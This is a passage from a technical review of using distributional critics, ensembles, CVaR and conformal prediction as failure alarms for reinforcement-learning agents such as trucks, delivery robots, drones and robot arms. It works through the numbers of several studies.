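| Ensemble of ten | Never | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble of ten | Return variance above 4 | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| Ensemble of ten | Return variance above 2.25 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ensemble of ten | Return variance above 2.25 or variance of means above 1 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

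Lowering the single agent's limit to 9 avoided about 12 collisions per 1,000 crossings and added roughly 140 seconds of waiting per collision avoided. Lowering it from 4 to 1 avoided about two more per 1,000 crossings, but added roughly three hours of waiting per collision avoided.

Handing control to a backup policy also compared well with training the agent to be cautious. At the same collision rate of 0.2%, the agent with a variance limit crossed the junction almost six seconds faster than the one trained on CVaR, and an operator could adjust the limit without retraining. But it had the help of a backup policy that worked well at this junction, which the CVaR agent lacked.

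The trigger was the variance of the return, not its lower tail. With these rewards the two are closely related. If the truck either crosses at once for 10 or crashes for −10, with crash probability p, the variance is 400p(1 − p), so a limit of 4 corresponds to a crash probability of about 1%. At that point the 5% quantile would still be 10, while the 5% CVaR would have dropped to 6. But uncertainty about how long the truck will wait also adds variance, because later rewards are discounted. Hoel and colleagues didn't test a trigger based on the lower tail, so the results don't show whether it would have done better.

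These results all came from familiar traffic. To test unfamiliar traffic, Hoel and colleagues raised the top speed of the other cars from 15 metres per second to as much as 25. They started the truck close to the junction, with a clear view, to remove the randomness caused by hidden cars. Collisions increased considerably as the cars got faster when there was no limit on disagreement. A strict limit kept collisions close to zero, but more episodes ran out of time because the truck kept waiting.

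An ensemble of ten ordinary critics, which predicted only mean returns, could also detect the fast cars, so detection did not require a return distribution. The ensemble's members did have to disagree enough. To create this disagreement, each member added the output of a fixed random network to its own, which training could cancel out only where there was data. The ensemble was worse at recognising dangerous situations when the random networks had too little weight or when it had too few members.

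The truck's input included the other cars' speeds, so a car at 23 metres per second made the input unusual. If the cars had driven at normal speeds but braked later than before, there would have been less in the input to cause disagreement.

### A pole that grows longer

If the spread of a learned return distribution partly reflects the agent's ignorance, a single distributional critic might be able to detect a changed environment without an ensemble. Stan's bachelor's thesis, *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks* (2025), tested this in CartPole, a simulation in which an agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. Stan trained a QR-DQN agent with ten quantiles on a pole of length 0.5, then changed the length and measured the spread between the 25% and 75% quantiles for the chosen action, averaged over the second half of each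 of 100 episodes.

| Pole length | Relative to training | Mean spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 times | 0.599 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 times | 0.186 |
| 0.5 | same | 0.185 |
| 0.55 | 1.1 times | 0.185 |
| 1 | 2 times | 2.18 |
| 2 | 4 times | 2.64 |
| 3 | 6 times | 2.19 |
| 10 | 20 times | 1.45 |
| 20 | 40 times | 1.03 |

CartPole's dynamics are deterministic, so even with the pole used in training, the spread of the learned return distribution doesn't reflect randomness in the environment. When the pole was made four times as long, the spread grew about fourteenfold. Stan's rule, which reports a change when the spread rises by more than 0.01, flagged every length except 0.45 and 0.55.

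The spread rose and then fell as the pole got longer, although the thesis that reports these figures concludes that it increases as the environment moves further from training. At forty times the original length, the spread was less than half of its peak. An alarm set at a spread of 2 would catch poles two to six times the original length but miss those twenty or forty times as long. The shortest pole could instead cause a false alarm, because its spread was more than three times the normal level even though the agent still balanced it for the full 500 steps.

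The decline may occur because the agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, but not the pole's length. The length can therefore affect the critic's predictions only by changing these readings. Very long poles tip slowly, which may keep the readings closer to values seen in training. Stan did not test this explanation. The results come from one trained agent and one random seed, so another agent might have a peak somewhere else or none at all. The measure also uses the middle half of the distribution, and the lower tail might behave differently.

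### What CVaR protects against

People often call CVaR a robust measure, which is true in a precise sense. CVaR at level a is the lowest mean return that reweighting the predicted outcomes can produce, if no outcome's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/a and the probabilities still add up to 1. The mean is lowest when the worst outcomes get the largest permitted weight until the total probability is used up. This puts all the weight on the worst fraction a of the distribution, whose mean is the CVaR.

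For the delivery robot at a = 5%, the factor is 20. A crash probability of 3% can therefore grow to 60%, and the mean becomes

0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50,

which is the 5% CVaR. In the icy city the crash probability is 30%, ten times the original figure. That is within the limit, and the mean of −20 is indeed above −50. An operator who had planned for an average of −50 would be safe. But the guarantee concerns only the mean. The icy city's own 5% CVaR is −90, far below the old one.

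Small changes at each step can use up the allowance quickly. If the new dynamics make some transitions 3% more likely, a path of 100 such transitions can become 1.03¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19 times as likely. The 5% CVaR still covers that change, but it may not cover the change over a few hundred steps.

CVaR also can't account for outcomes to which the critic assigns zero probability, because multiplying zero by 20 still gives zero. If the critic predicts a return of 10 with certainty, its CVaR is 10 at every level, even if the new city is icy. If a crash there reduces the return by 900 instead of 90, reweighting the old outcomes can't capture that loss.

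A navigation experiment shows how well a cautious system can cope with new conditions when its model of the outcomes stays correct. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to cross a crowd of 20 moving obstacles, with a safety layer that limits the CVaR of a collision measure. The robot reached its goal in 97.0% of test episodes, falling to 88.2% with 30 obstacles and 95.2% with larger obstacles. A controller with a fixed CVaR limit and no learned policy reached 40.4% and 47.2% in those two new conditions, so CVaR alone doesn't explain the success. The simulator also gave the safety layer the parameters of the obstacles' random motion, whereas a learned return distribution isn't given the correct parameters after a shift.

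### Penalties for unfamiliar actions

Offline reinforcement learning inherently involves a shift between training and deployment. The agent learns only from a fixed set of records, but its new policy may choose actions that rarely appear in them. Conservative Q-learning is one of several methods that lower the critic's estimates for such actions.

One way to handle unfamiliar actions is to penalise disagreement between critics. Suppose three critics value a familiar action at 6.8, 7 and 7.2, and an unfamiliar one at −3, 9 and 15. Both averages are 7, but an agent that uses the lowest estimate will strongly prefer the familiar action. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises this approach by turning the critics' estimates into a set of plausible values for all the actions in a state, then looking for a policy that is robust to the whole set.

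Another way is to distort the return distribution. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an optional step that reweights sampled returns y by exp(−ηy) before the critic learns from them, so that low returns count for more. With η = 0.01, the critic's estimate of the delivery robot's crash probability would rise from 3% to 7.8%. Repeating the step at three successive states would raise the estimate to 38%, ignoring discounting. The paper's main experiments omit the step.

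As with conservative Q-learning, the lowered estimates are not calibrated, so after the reweighting, an alarm set at Chow's threshold of 5% would sound when the robot should continue. A penalty for disagreement instead makes low values ambiguous, since the action may be dangerous or just rare in the data. Either can be a reason to stop, but only rarity is a reason to collect more data.

It is therefore better to monitor with an undistorted critic and report uncertainty from limited data separately. Li and colleagues propose two diagnostics for this uncertainty: the disagreement between two critics, and the probability the critics assign to returns that the data do not support. In a test on one task, the critics' error and disagreement both tended to rise as the actions moved in steps from recorded to random.

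### Recent tests of shift detectors

Detectors can also look for a shift directly, without predicting returns. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight such detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. Each detector learned from 30 normal flights and scored 20 flights with each fault, with the fault beginning a third of the way through the flight. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

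The detector with the highest average, 0.874, compares the next state with the predictions of a dynamics model. A detector based on disagreement between several such models averaged 0.720. Its score depends only on the current state and action, not the next state. Disagreement between critics has the same limitation, although this test included no critics or return distributions.

The table gives the AUROC of the best detector for each of six faults and the average number of steps that detector took to raise an alarm. A value of 334, the maximum, means that the detector never raised one.

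| Fault | Best AUROC | Steps until alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Stuck engine control | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements exaggerated | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements gradually exaggerated | 0.869 | 326 |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 323 |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 |

Sensor noise was easy to detect. Changes in the dynamics were harder, and even a detector that was good at scoring abnormal moments above normal ones could raise the alarm far too late. The dynamics model's alarm threshold was the highest score from held-out normal data, and faulty flights often didn't exceed it until late. For exaggerated movements, a detector that tracked simple statistics over recent steps had a slightly lower AUROC than the dynamics model, at 0.899, but raised the alarm sooner, after 27 steps.

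Mittag and colleagues also found that detector scores can drift during a normal flight. One detector had an AUROC of 0.901 when they compared moments after the fault with moments before it, but only 0.539 when they compared faulty and normal flights at the same time step. Tests of a tail monitor also need to compare faulty and normal episodes at the same time step, because predicted returns change over the course of a normal episode too.

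A simple detector can be effective. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only two statistics, an average over the episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. Across standard tests, it matched or beat more elaborate detectors, with an average accuracy gain of about 5 percentage points and roughly 600 times less computation.

### Manipulated observations

Delayed observations are hard to detect because each one is a normal reading that arrives at the wrong time. An attacker who falsifies an agent's input can exploit the same weakness. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* notes that adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, often differ only slightly from training samples. They lie much closer to the training data than natural anomalies do, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar inputs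 may miss them. In power grids, attackers can inject false measurements that evade conventional anomaly detection.

A return distribution alone offers little protection against falsified inputs, because the critic usually receives the same input as the policy. If an attacker shows the delivery robot a fake image of an empty street, even a perfect critic will output the return distribution for an empty street. A separate sensor that the attacker does not control could show that the street is not empty.

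## Can recalibration or conformal prediction repair the estimates?

A monitor can work even if its quantile estimates are wrong, as long as its score is higher in dangerous states than in safe ones and its threshold is in the right place. Recalibration and conformal prediction use held-out outcomes to correct the score's scale or set the threshold. In their usual forms, neither changes how the score ranks states.

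### Ranking and scale

Suppose the delivery robot makes equally many trips on three streets, and two critics predict its crash probability.

| Street | True probability | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Ordinary | 3% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Icy | 30% | 3% | 1% |

Critic A's predictions are ten times too low, so an alarm at Chow's threshold of 5% would never sound. But they rank the streets correctly, and multiplying them by ten corrects them completely. Critic B's predictions are right on average, but they are lower for the riskier streets. Isotonic regression can't reverse that order because it only fits curves that never fall, so it predicts 11.3% for every street. These new predictions are calibrated on average, but they are all above 5%, so the alarm sounds on every street.

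*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on systems that check scientific claims, calls a confidence score rank-calibrated if expected loss never rises as confidence rises. It proves that with such a score, a stricter threshold cannot raise the average loss among the cases the system accepts. Critic A's score is rank-calibrated without any repair.

The same distinction appears in image classification. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measured how far classifiers that can abstain fall short of a perfect ordering, which would accept all the correct predictions first. Temperature scaling, a recalibration method that adjusts a single number, made the probabilities much more accurate but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because averaging can reorder the cases.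 Histogram binning, another recalibration method, damages the ordering because it gives every score in a range the same value, so the monitor can no longer rank those cases.

Rabanser and Papernot also describe a useful test, which is to train a second model to predict where the first will be wrong and see whether it beats the first model's own scores. If it does, the ranking can still improve. Prasad's isotonic repair of the MinAtar critics removed false trade-offs only by shrinking nearly every prediction. Prasad also tried a test similar to Rabanser and Papernot's, in which thirteen features of the distributions' shape identified the false predictions no better than the size of the predicted gap alone.

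Recalibration data also have to come from the moments when the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor acts when its score first crosses the threshold, which is more likely to happen when noise pushes the score towards danger. A critic that is calibrated over all steps can therefore overestimate the risk when it triggers an alarm. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies language models that may abandon a problem partway, fits isotonic regression to the estimates at the moment of abstention, with whether the answer would have been correct as the target.

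### Setting a threshold from held-out episodes

Split conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming that the scores are accurate. The score can be any number that rises with danger, such as the predicted crash probability or the CVaR with its sign reversed. To limit false alarms to a share α of successful episodes, an engineer takes four steps:

1. Freeze the policy and the critic, and collect n successful episodes that played no part in training.
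2. Record the highest score in each episode.
3. Sort these n maxima and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Sound the alarm whenever a new episode's score exceeds that value.

Suppose nine successful trips had maximum predicted crash probabilities of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 14%, and the operator accepts false alarms in 20% of successful trips. The threshold is the eighth-lowest value (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 9%. If the next successful trip resembles the other nine, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked from lowest to highest. It exceeds the threshold only in ninth or tenth place, so the probability of a false alarm is 20%.

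This argument holds only if the ten trips are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Independent trips under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive steps within a trip are not, which is why *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates its detector on whole episodes. The limit then applies to the chance of any false alarm during an episode, however many times the monitor checks.

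The "+ 1" in the third step matters when there are few episodes. With 20 episodes and α = 5%, the correct position is the 20th. Without the correction, it would be the 19th, and the probability of a false alarm would be 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a robot failure detector, omits the correction and so treats its error level as approximate.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) points out that a single threshold for the whole episode is simple but conservative. If a robot's score is normally 6% when crossing a road and 1% on the pavement, a score of 5% on the pavement is abnormal but falls below a threshold of 9%. The alternative is a threshold that changes over time. The engineer averages the scores from some successful episodes at each step, then adds a margin based on how far scores in other successful episodes normally rise above that average.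 With a margin of 3 percentage points, the threshold is 4% on the pavement and 9% at the crossing. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) applies this kind of threshold to a predictor of future success, which is close to a critic. The method works best when episodes have similar timing, because a robot delayed at a red light would reach the crossing after the threshold had dropped.

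### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, and the standard guarantee controls only this average, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes. The true false-alarm rate for one particular set can be higher or lower. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that this rate follows a Beta distribution when there are no ties. With 19 episodes and α = 5%, the threshold is the largest of the 19 episode maxima, and the probability that the true rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. With 199 episodes, that probability is about 0.4%.

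The false-alarm rate is also an average over places, so the monitor could raise all its false alarms on busy streets. Similarly, a quantile's coverage can be correct on average even if it is wrong on every street. Separate thresholds for different places would fix this, but each would need its own calibration episodes.

More importantly, calibrating on successful episodes does not limit how many failures the alarm misses. An alarm that sounds at random in 5% of episodes meets a 5% limit on false alarms but catches only 5% of failures. Limiting misses requires data from failed episodes. With nine of them, an operator can find the peak score in each and set the threshold just below the lowest peak. The alarm will then miss a similar future failure with a probability of at most 10%. The peaks should include only scores that come early enough for someone to act, because otherwise a score that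 jumps at the moment of impact would count as a warning. At a crash rate of 3%, collecting nine failures takes about 300 trips.

The guarantee also fails when conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists several ordinary causes of such changes, including hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators behave. The false-alarm rate may not reveal the problem. If the robot cannot sense ice, successful trips in the icy city produce the same scores as before, and 5% of them still cause an alarm. But crashes are ten times as frequent, and the monitor detects no larger a share of them. Rabanser and Papernot found that ranking suffers too. As they corrupted images more severely, their classifiers fell further short of a perfect ordering.

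Conformal methods can control CVaR directly as well as error rates. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) does this for losses that are exchangeable and move in only one direction as the threshold changes. Crash losses meet the second condition if an earlier alarm never makes a crash worse, but an alarm that stops a robot halfway across a junction can do so. The condition also fails if the loss includes a penalty for unnecessary stops, because lowering the threshold then reduces one of the two parts, crash losses or the penalty, and increases the other.

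### Intervals for the return

Conformal prediction can also produce a range for the return itself, which an operator might use to correct a critic before deploying a new policy. The available records usually come from an old policy, so the operator has to make them resemble records the new policy would produce.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) keeps only some of the old policy's records, so that each action is as common among them as it would be under the new policy. For each record, the method draws a random action and keeps the record if the draw matches the action taken. The chance of drawing an action is proportional to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy turned left 80% of the time and right 20%, and the new one will turn each way half the time. The method then draws left 20% of the time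 and right 80%, so the left turns it keeps make up 16% of all records, and so do the right turns. Drawing from the new policy instead would keep half of each group, and 80% of the remaining records would still be left turns.

That leaves 32% of the records after one decision and about 0.3%, or 7 out of 2,000, after five. Zhang and colleagues call this the "curse of horizon" and leave it unsolved, although variants of their method that reuse more data reduce it.

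The method assumes that the old policy had some chance of taking every action and that no unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome. The interval is guaranteed to have at least the stated coverage for any number of records if the old policy's action probabilities are known exactly, but only in the limit of unlimited data if they have to be estimated. On data from a video platform with two million daily users, four versions of the method covered between 89.6% and 91.0% of outcomes, against a target of 90%. But there was only one decision per user, whether to show a pop-up, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work on long robot tasks.

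Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, extended the idea to tasks that never end, where nobody can observe the full return. They use k real rewards and fill in the rest from the distributional critic:

pseudo-return = R₀ + γR₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × (a random draw from the critic's distribution after k steps).

With k = 3, γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 and a draw of −20, the pseudo-return is 2.71 − 14.58 = −11.87.

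Neighbouring segments of a trajectory are strongly dependent, so Gan and colleagues pool all the k-step segments and draw random subsamples. They favour segments that start in states like those where the new policy will start and contain actions it would be likely to choose. The action weight is a product of only k probability ratios. If each ratio is 1.5, the weight is about 3.4 for three steps but about 190,000 for 30, so using short segments avoids much of the curse of horizon. They repeat the subsampling many times and combine the resulting intervals.

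In a simulation with two states and a discount factor of 0.8, the 90% intervals performed as follows.

| Real rewards used (k) | Coverage, same policy | Width | Coverage, new policy | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 7.78 | 87% | 7.57 |
| 2 | 90% | 8.24 | 91% | 8.13 |
| 3 | 91% | 8.56 | 92% | 8.47 |
| 5 | 92% | 9.00 | 93% | 8.90 |
| 8 | 94% | 9.50 | 94% | 9.26 |

The uncorrected critic's intervals covered too few returns here and in a second simulation with continuous states. With k = 1, the pseudo-returns depend heavily on that critic, and coverage remains slightly low. Larger values of k make the intervals wider than necessary, and Gan and colleagues suggest k = 2 or 3.

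These are good results under fairly easy conditions. The new policy differed only mildly from the old one. For example, it moved from the first state to the second with probability 50% instead of 40%. Gan and colleagues also tuned how to combine the intervals using long simulated runs that showed nearly the whole return. An operator of a real robot may not have such runs.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than the measured coverage. Even with unlimited calibration data and perfect weights, it allows coverage to fall short of the target by up to √(2LγᵏW), where L is the highest density of the return and W is the critic's expected worst Wasserstein error over all states. With L = 0.1, W = 1 and γ = 0.8, the shortfall could be 40 percentage points at k = 1 and 18 at k = 8. The guarantee also requires returns to have a smooth density, and the delivery robot's returns don't.

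A more serious problem for a tail alarm is that the main version of the method produces an interval equal to the mean plus or minus a constant. The delivery robot's mean return is 7. A successful trip differs from that mean by 3 and a crash by 97, so the 90% interval runs from 4 to 10. This interval covers 97% of returns, which is above the target, but it misses every crash. Because the constant is the same in every state, an alarm based on the interval's lower end ranks states exactly as an ordinary critic's mean would.

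Gan and colleagues note that their framework accepts other scores, including ones based on predicted quantiles. For a tail monitor, a natural choice is the predicted 5% quantile minus the actual return. The monitor then subtracts the 95% quantile of these differences, with the usual small-sample correction, from every prediction. Because every prediction shifts by the same amount, this keeps the differences the critic predicts between states but can't add any that it missed. The critic that estimated −80 for both the quiet and the busy street already had 5% of returns below its estimate overall, so the amount subtracted would be about zero and the estimates would stay wrong on both streets.

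### Calibrating the critic during training

In *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024) tried to build calibration into training. Their agent uses evidential learning, in which a network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. One output, ν, acts like a count of imaginary observations. The epistemic uncertainty is the estimated randomness divided by ν, so a randomness of 8 with ν = 4 gives 2. This separates epistemic uncertainty from randomness without an ensemble.

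An extra loss term pushes each quantile up or down when the share of training targets below it differs from its stated level. But those targets come from bootstrapping, so even a quantile that matches them perfectly can be wrong about real returns. Stutts and colleagues acknowledge that the usual coverage guarantee may not hold in reinforcement learning, because it assumes that new data resemble the calibration data.

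Stutts and colleagues tested their method in five MinAtar games, but they measured scores rather than how often the predicted intervals contained the actual returns. In four of the games, their agent's best episode scored higher than the best episode from Clements and colleagues' method. They turned off the games' random action repeats, partly because the repeats interfered with calibration. A return distribution is supposed to describe this kind of randomness, so the scores are weak evidence that the method would fix an unreliable tail-risk warning.

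### How many episodes a rare failure needs

A false-alarm level of 1% requires at least 99 episodes, because the threshold's position in the sorted list is 0.99(n + 1), which is past the end of the list when n is smaller. With fewer episodes, the threshold would be infinite and the alarm would never sound. A 5% level requires at least 19 episodes, the number that *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used for each task.

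These minimums guarantee the rate only on average. With 99 episodes, the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. To reduce that probability to 5%, the engineer needs 299 episodes, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) traces this kind of calculation to Wilks's work on tolerance limits.

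| Highest acceptable rate | Episodes for the average guarantee | Episodes for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The last column is also the number of episodes an operator must observe without a failure to conclude that the failure rate is below the stated level. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of 299 successes in a row would be just under 5%. If one episode fails, the operator needs 473 episodes instead of 299.

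Calibrating on failures takes far more data. If one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash, collecting the nine failures needed to limit misses to 10% takes about 90,000 trips. Simulated crashes are easier to collect, but the guarantee then covers real crashes only if they resemble the simulated ones. Fitting a curve to the tail and extrapolating, as risk managers do with financial losses, replaces the missing data with an assumption about the curve's shape.

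### Updating the threshold during deployment

If conditions drift, the operator can keep adjusting the threshold. Gan and colleagues mention adaptive conformal prediction as a separate line of work for agents that operate online. A simple version for a 5% false-alarm rate raises the threshold by 0.95 percentage points after each false alarm and lowers it by 0.05 points after each successful episode without one. The changes cancel out when 5% of successful episodes cause an alarm.

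After n successful episodes, the threshold has moved by the number of false alarms minus 0.05n, in percentage points. Predicted crash probabilities lie between 0 and 100%, and the rule turns the threshold back as soon as it leaves that range, so its net movement can't exceed 101 points. The share of false alarms is therefore within 101/n of 5%, however the weather changes. This limit is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 successful episodes and 1 point after 10,000. Larger adjustments would tighten it but make the threshold jump around more.

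The long-run average can hide a month with far too many alarms followed by one with far too few. The rule also responds only to false alarms, so it would not react to ice that the robot cannot sense. A rule that lowers the threshold after missed failures would react, but only once the operator knows about them. Suppose the robots make 100 trips a day and customers report damaged parcels three days later. If ice raises the damage rate from 3% to 30%, about 90 parcels are damaged before the first report can change the threshold.

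Pseudo-returns would shorten the wait because they need only k real rewards. But with γ = 0.99 and k = 10, the critic's prediction still has a weight of 0.90, and that prediction is out of date after conditions change.

If every alarm makes the robot stop, the operator never sees what would have happened otherwise and can't tell which alarms were false. The operator can first record the monitor's alarms without acting on them. Later, the operator could let the robot continue after a random one in ten alarms and count each of those trips ten times, but this would allow some of the crashes that the monitor was installed to prevent.

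## What have robots shown?

Engineers have used learned return distributions on drones, legged robots, cars and robot arms. Most of these projects used the distribution to choose actions or adjust the robot's caution, and hardly any tested it as a warning. Success at choosing actions is weak evidence that the distribution would work as an alarm, because choosing only requires ranking the tail risks correctly, while a fixed alarm threshold also requires accurate estimates of their size.

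### A car that learns from its own crashes

Stachowicz and Levine developed *RACER* for a tenth-scale off-road car that learns by driving, so its training crashes are real. The method trains several distributional critics separately and averages their distributions into one mixture. The policy maximises the CVaR of that mixture. This CVaR falls when outcomes are random and when the critics disagree.

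Suppose the delivery robot has five such critics. One predicts a 30% crash probability and the other four predict none. The mixture has a crash probability of 6%, so its 5% CVaR is −90, while its mean is still 4. Averaging the five separate CVaRs would give −10. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the mixture's CVaR is never higher than this average, so disagreement among the critics can only make the agent more cautious.

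The car also starts with a low speed limit, which training raises only as far as the CVaR allows. Training widens the predicted distribution for actions beyond the limit to discourage speeds the car hasn't tried.

During training on the real car, RACER failed twice and a standard method failed four times. Two of the standard method's failures happened above 2 metres per second, while none of RACER's did. RACER also ended up faster, at 3.32 metres per second against 2.92. But with only six failures in total, a split at least this favourable to RACER would occur 34% of the time even if both methods failed at the same rate.

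The simulations are much stronger evidence. Over 250,000 steps on flat ground, RACER rolled the car an average of 69 times, compared with 287 for the standard method. RACER rolled it 122 times without the treatment of epistemic uncertainty and 108 times without the growing speed limit.

The best evidence for a warning is a single simulated sequence that ends in a rollover. Shortly before the end, only one critic in the ensemble had a peak at the failure, but that was enough to lower the mixture's CVaR. A monitor with one distributional critic would probably have missed it. In another sequence, the critics predicted a likely rollover and the car steered out of it. An operator who treated every alarm without a failure as false would have misclassified that one, because the danger was real. Two chosen sequences can't give a false-alarm rate. Also, because of the deliberate widening, a low CVaR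 for a fast action may only mean that the car hasn't tried it yet.

### Robot arms and late interventions

A robot arm often learns with a person standing by to take over, but people are inconsistent about when they step in. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of failing robots five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

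In GAINS, the robot receives +10 for completing the task and −1 for a safety violation or for the step just before a person intervenes. The same state can therefore lead to different returns depending on how quickly the person reacts, and a distributional critic can represent that spread. At each step the policy proposes several actions. The robot averages the critics' lower quantiles for each action and takes the one with the highest average.

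In a simulated box-arranging task, removing this selection step added an average of 28 safety violations during training and lowered the success rate by 13.4%. A violation meant that the robot left the workspace, moved too fast or hit itself. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS reached a success rate above 90% within 35 to 60 minutes.

The "lower quantiles" here are the lowest 50% or 70% of the distribution, depending on the task, so they cover much more than the tail. The Huber threshold is 10, the same size as the success reward, so nearly all errors fall in the squared part of the loss and the outputs are closer to expectiles than to quantiles. These choices don't necessarily hurt the ranking of a handful of actions, but they would matter for an alarm that relies on a stated probability. The critic also can't distinguish an approaching violation from an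 approaching human hand, because both carry a penalty of 1.

Violation counts can also mislead when a robot avoids violations by making little progress. This happened when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues went back to a smaller Huber threshold. Violations fell, but so did the success rate, by 30.7%.

### A spacecraft with a known best answer

Abdin (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a spacecraft that inspects up to four objects in 25 days. Some inspections are risky. They earn a premium of 2.5 if they succeed but have a 15% chance of failing, which costs 8. A critic with 200 quantiles predicts the return for each possible next target, and the planner picks the highest value of

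mean − λ × variance.

A mission counts as a loss if its total return is below zero.

| Planner | Mean return | Variance | Missions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | 12.9% |
| λ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 10.0% |
| λ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 7.5% |
| Random choice of target | 7.01 | 34.0 | 13.1% |

The most cautious planner gives up about a quarter of the mean return and avoids 54 losses per 1,000 missions. It therefore gives up about 43 units of return for each loss avoided, or the return from almost five average missions. An operator should accept this trade only if a lost mission is at least about 43 units worse than the reward already reflects. The planner also has a lower mean return than choosing targets at random.

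The problem is small enough to enumerate every possible order of visits. At equal variance, the learned planners achieved 94% to 96% of the highest possible mean return, so the distribution supported good choices. Abdin did not report how often actual returns fell below the predicted quantiles. The planner also receives each target's failure probability as an input, whereas a monitor usually must infer the danger from less direct evidence.

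### A drone that adjusts its own caution

A fixed level of caution wastes time in open space. Liu, Van Kampen and De Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, let a 27.5-gram drone change its CVaR level in flight. The drone detects obstacles with four lasers, one in each direction, so it misses anything between the beams. It uses an IQN critic, trained once across many CVaR levels, and at every step it computes

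lower-tail variance = average of (quantile − median)² over the lower half of the quantiles.

The drone then picks its next action by the CVaR at the level

10% + 90% × 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

After each step, the rule subtracts the latest change in the lower-tail variance from x. If x starts at 4, the level starts at 98% and the drone practically maximises its mean return. The level falls to 55% once the variance has risen by 4 in total, and to 12% once it has risen by 8.

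The changes add up, so x depends only on the difference between the current variance and the variance at take-off. A drone that takes off in a dangerous place therefore treats that danger as normal. The measure also fails when a crash becomes likely. For a robot whose return is 10, or −90 if it crashes, the lower-tail variance is 600 at a crash probability of 3% and 9,800 at 49%. At 50% it drops to zero because the median return is now −90, and the rule would make the robot take more risks. The drone's returns vary more smoothly because they also depend on flight time, but an alarm based on the same score would also need to check the median.

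Liu and colleagues compared the adaptive drone with fixed CVaR levels on 100 random simulated courses with 12 obstacles each.

| CVaR level | Reached the goal | Collided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 57% | 41% | 8.1 s |
| 50% | 66% | 28% | 9.5 s |
| 25% | 67% | 25% | 13.2 s |
| 10% | 59% | 17% | 18.5 s |
| Adaptive | 70% | 15% | 11.8 s |

The remaining flights ran out of time. The adaptive drone was about as safe as the most cautious fixed setting and much faster.

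Real flights gave similar results. Each drone flew 15 times across three cluttered rooms. The drone that maximised its mean return collided five times, while the adaptive drone and the one fixed at 10% never collided. The adaptive drone was also about 15% to 20% faster than the one fixed at 10%. Fifteen flights without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 18%. In another test with a U-shaped obstacle, every drone got stuck in the corner, probably because such shapes were rare in training.

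In one simulated flight, the lower-tail variance rose as the drone entered the cluttered middle of the course and fell again as it left. This suggests that the variance carries information about danger. But Liu and colleagues did not count how often it rose before a collision or compare it with a simple rule that makes the drone more cautious when a laser detects something nearby.

### Legged robots with a risk setting

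*Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* describes a controller that works more like an alarm. The controller measures the gap between the 25% and 75% quantiles of the predicted return and switches the robot to a cautious policy when the gap is large. On a simulated race track, the gap widened when robots stepped off a platform or crossed obstacles, and the switching controller received more reward than policies with a fixed level of caution. The tests on a real robot covered the cautious policy but not the switching.

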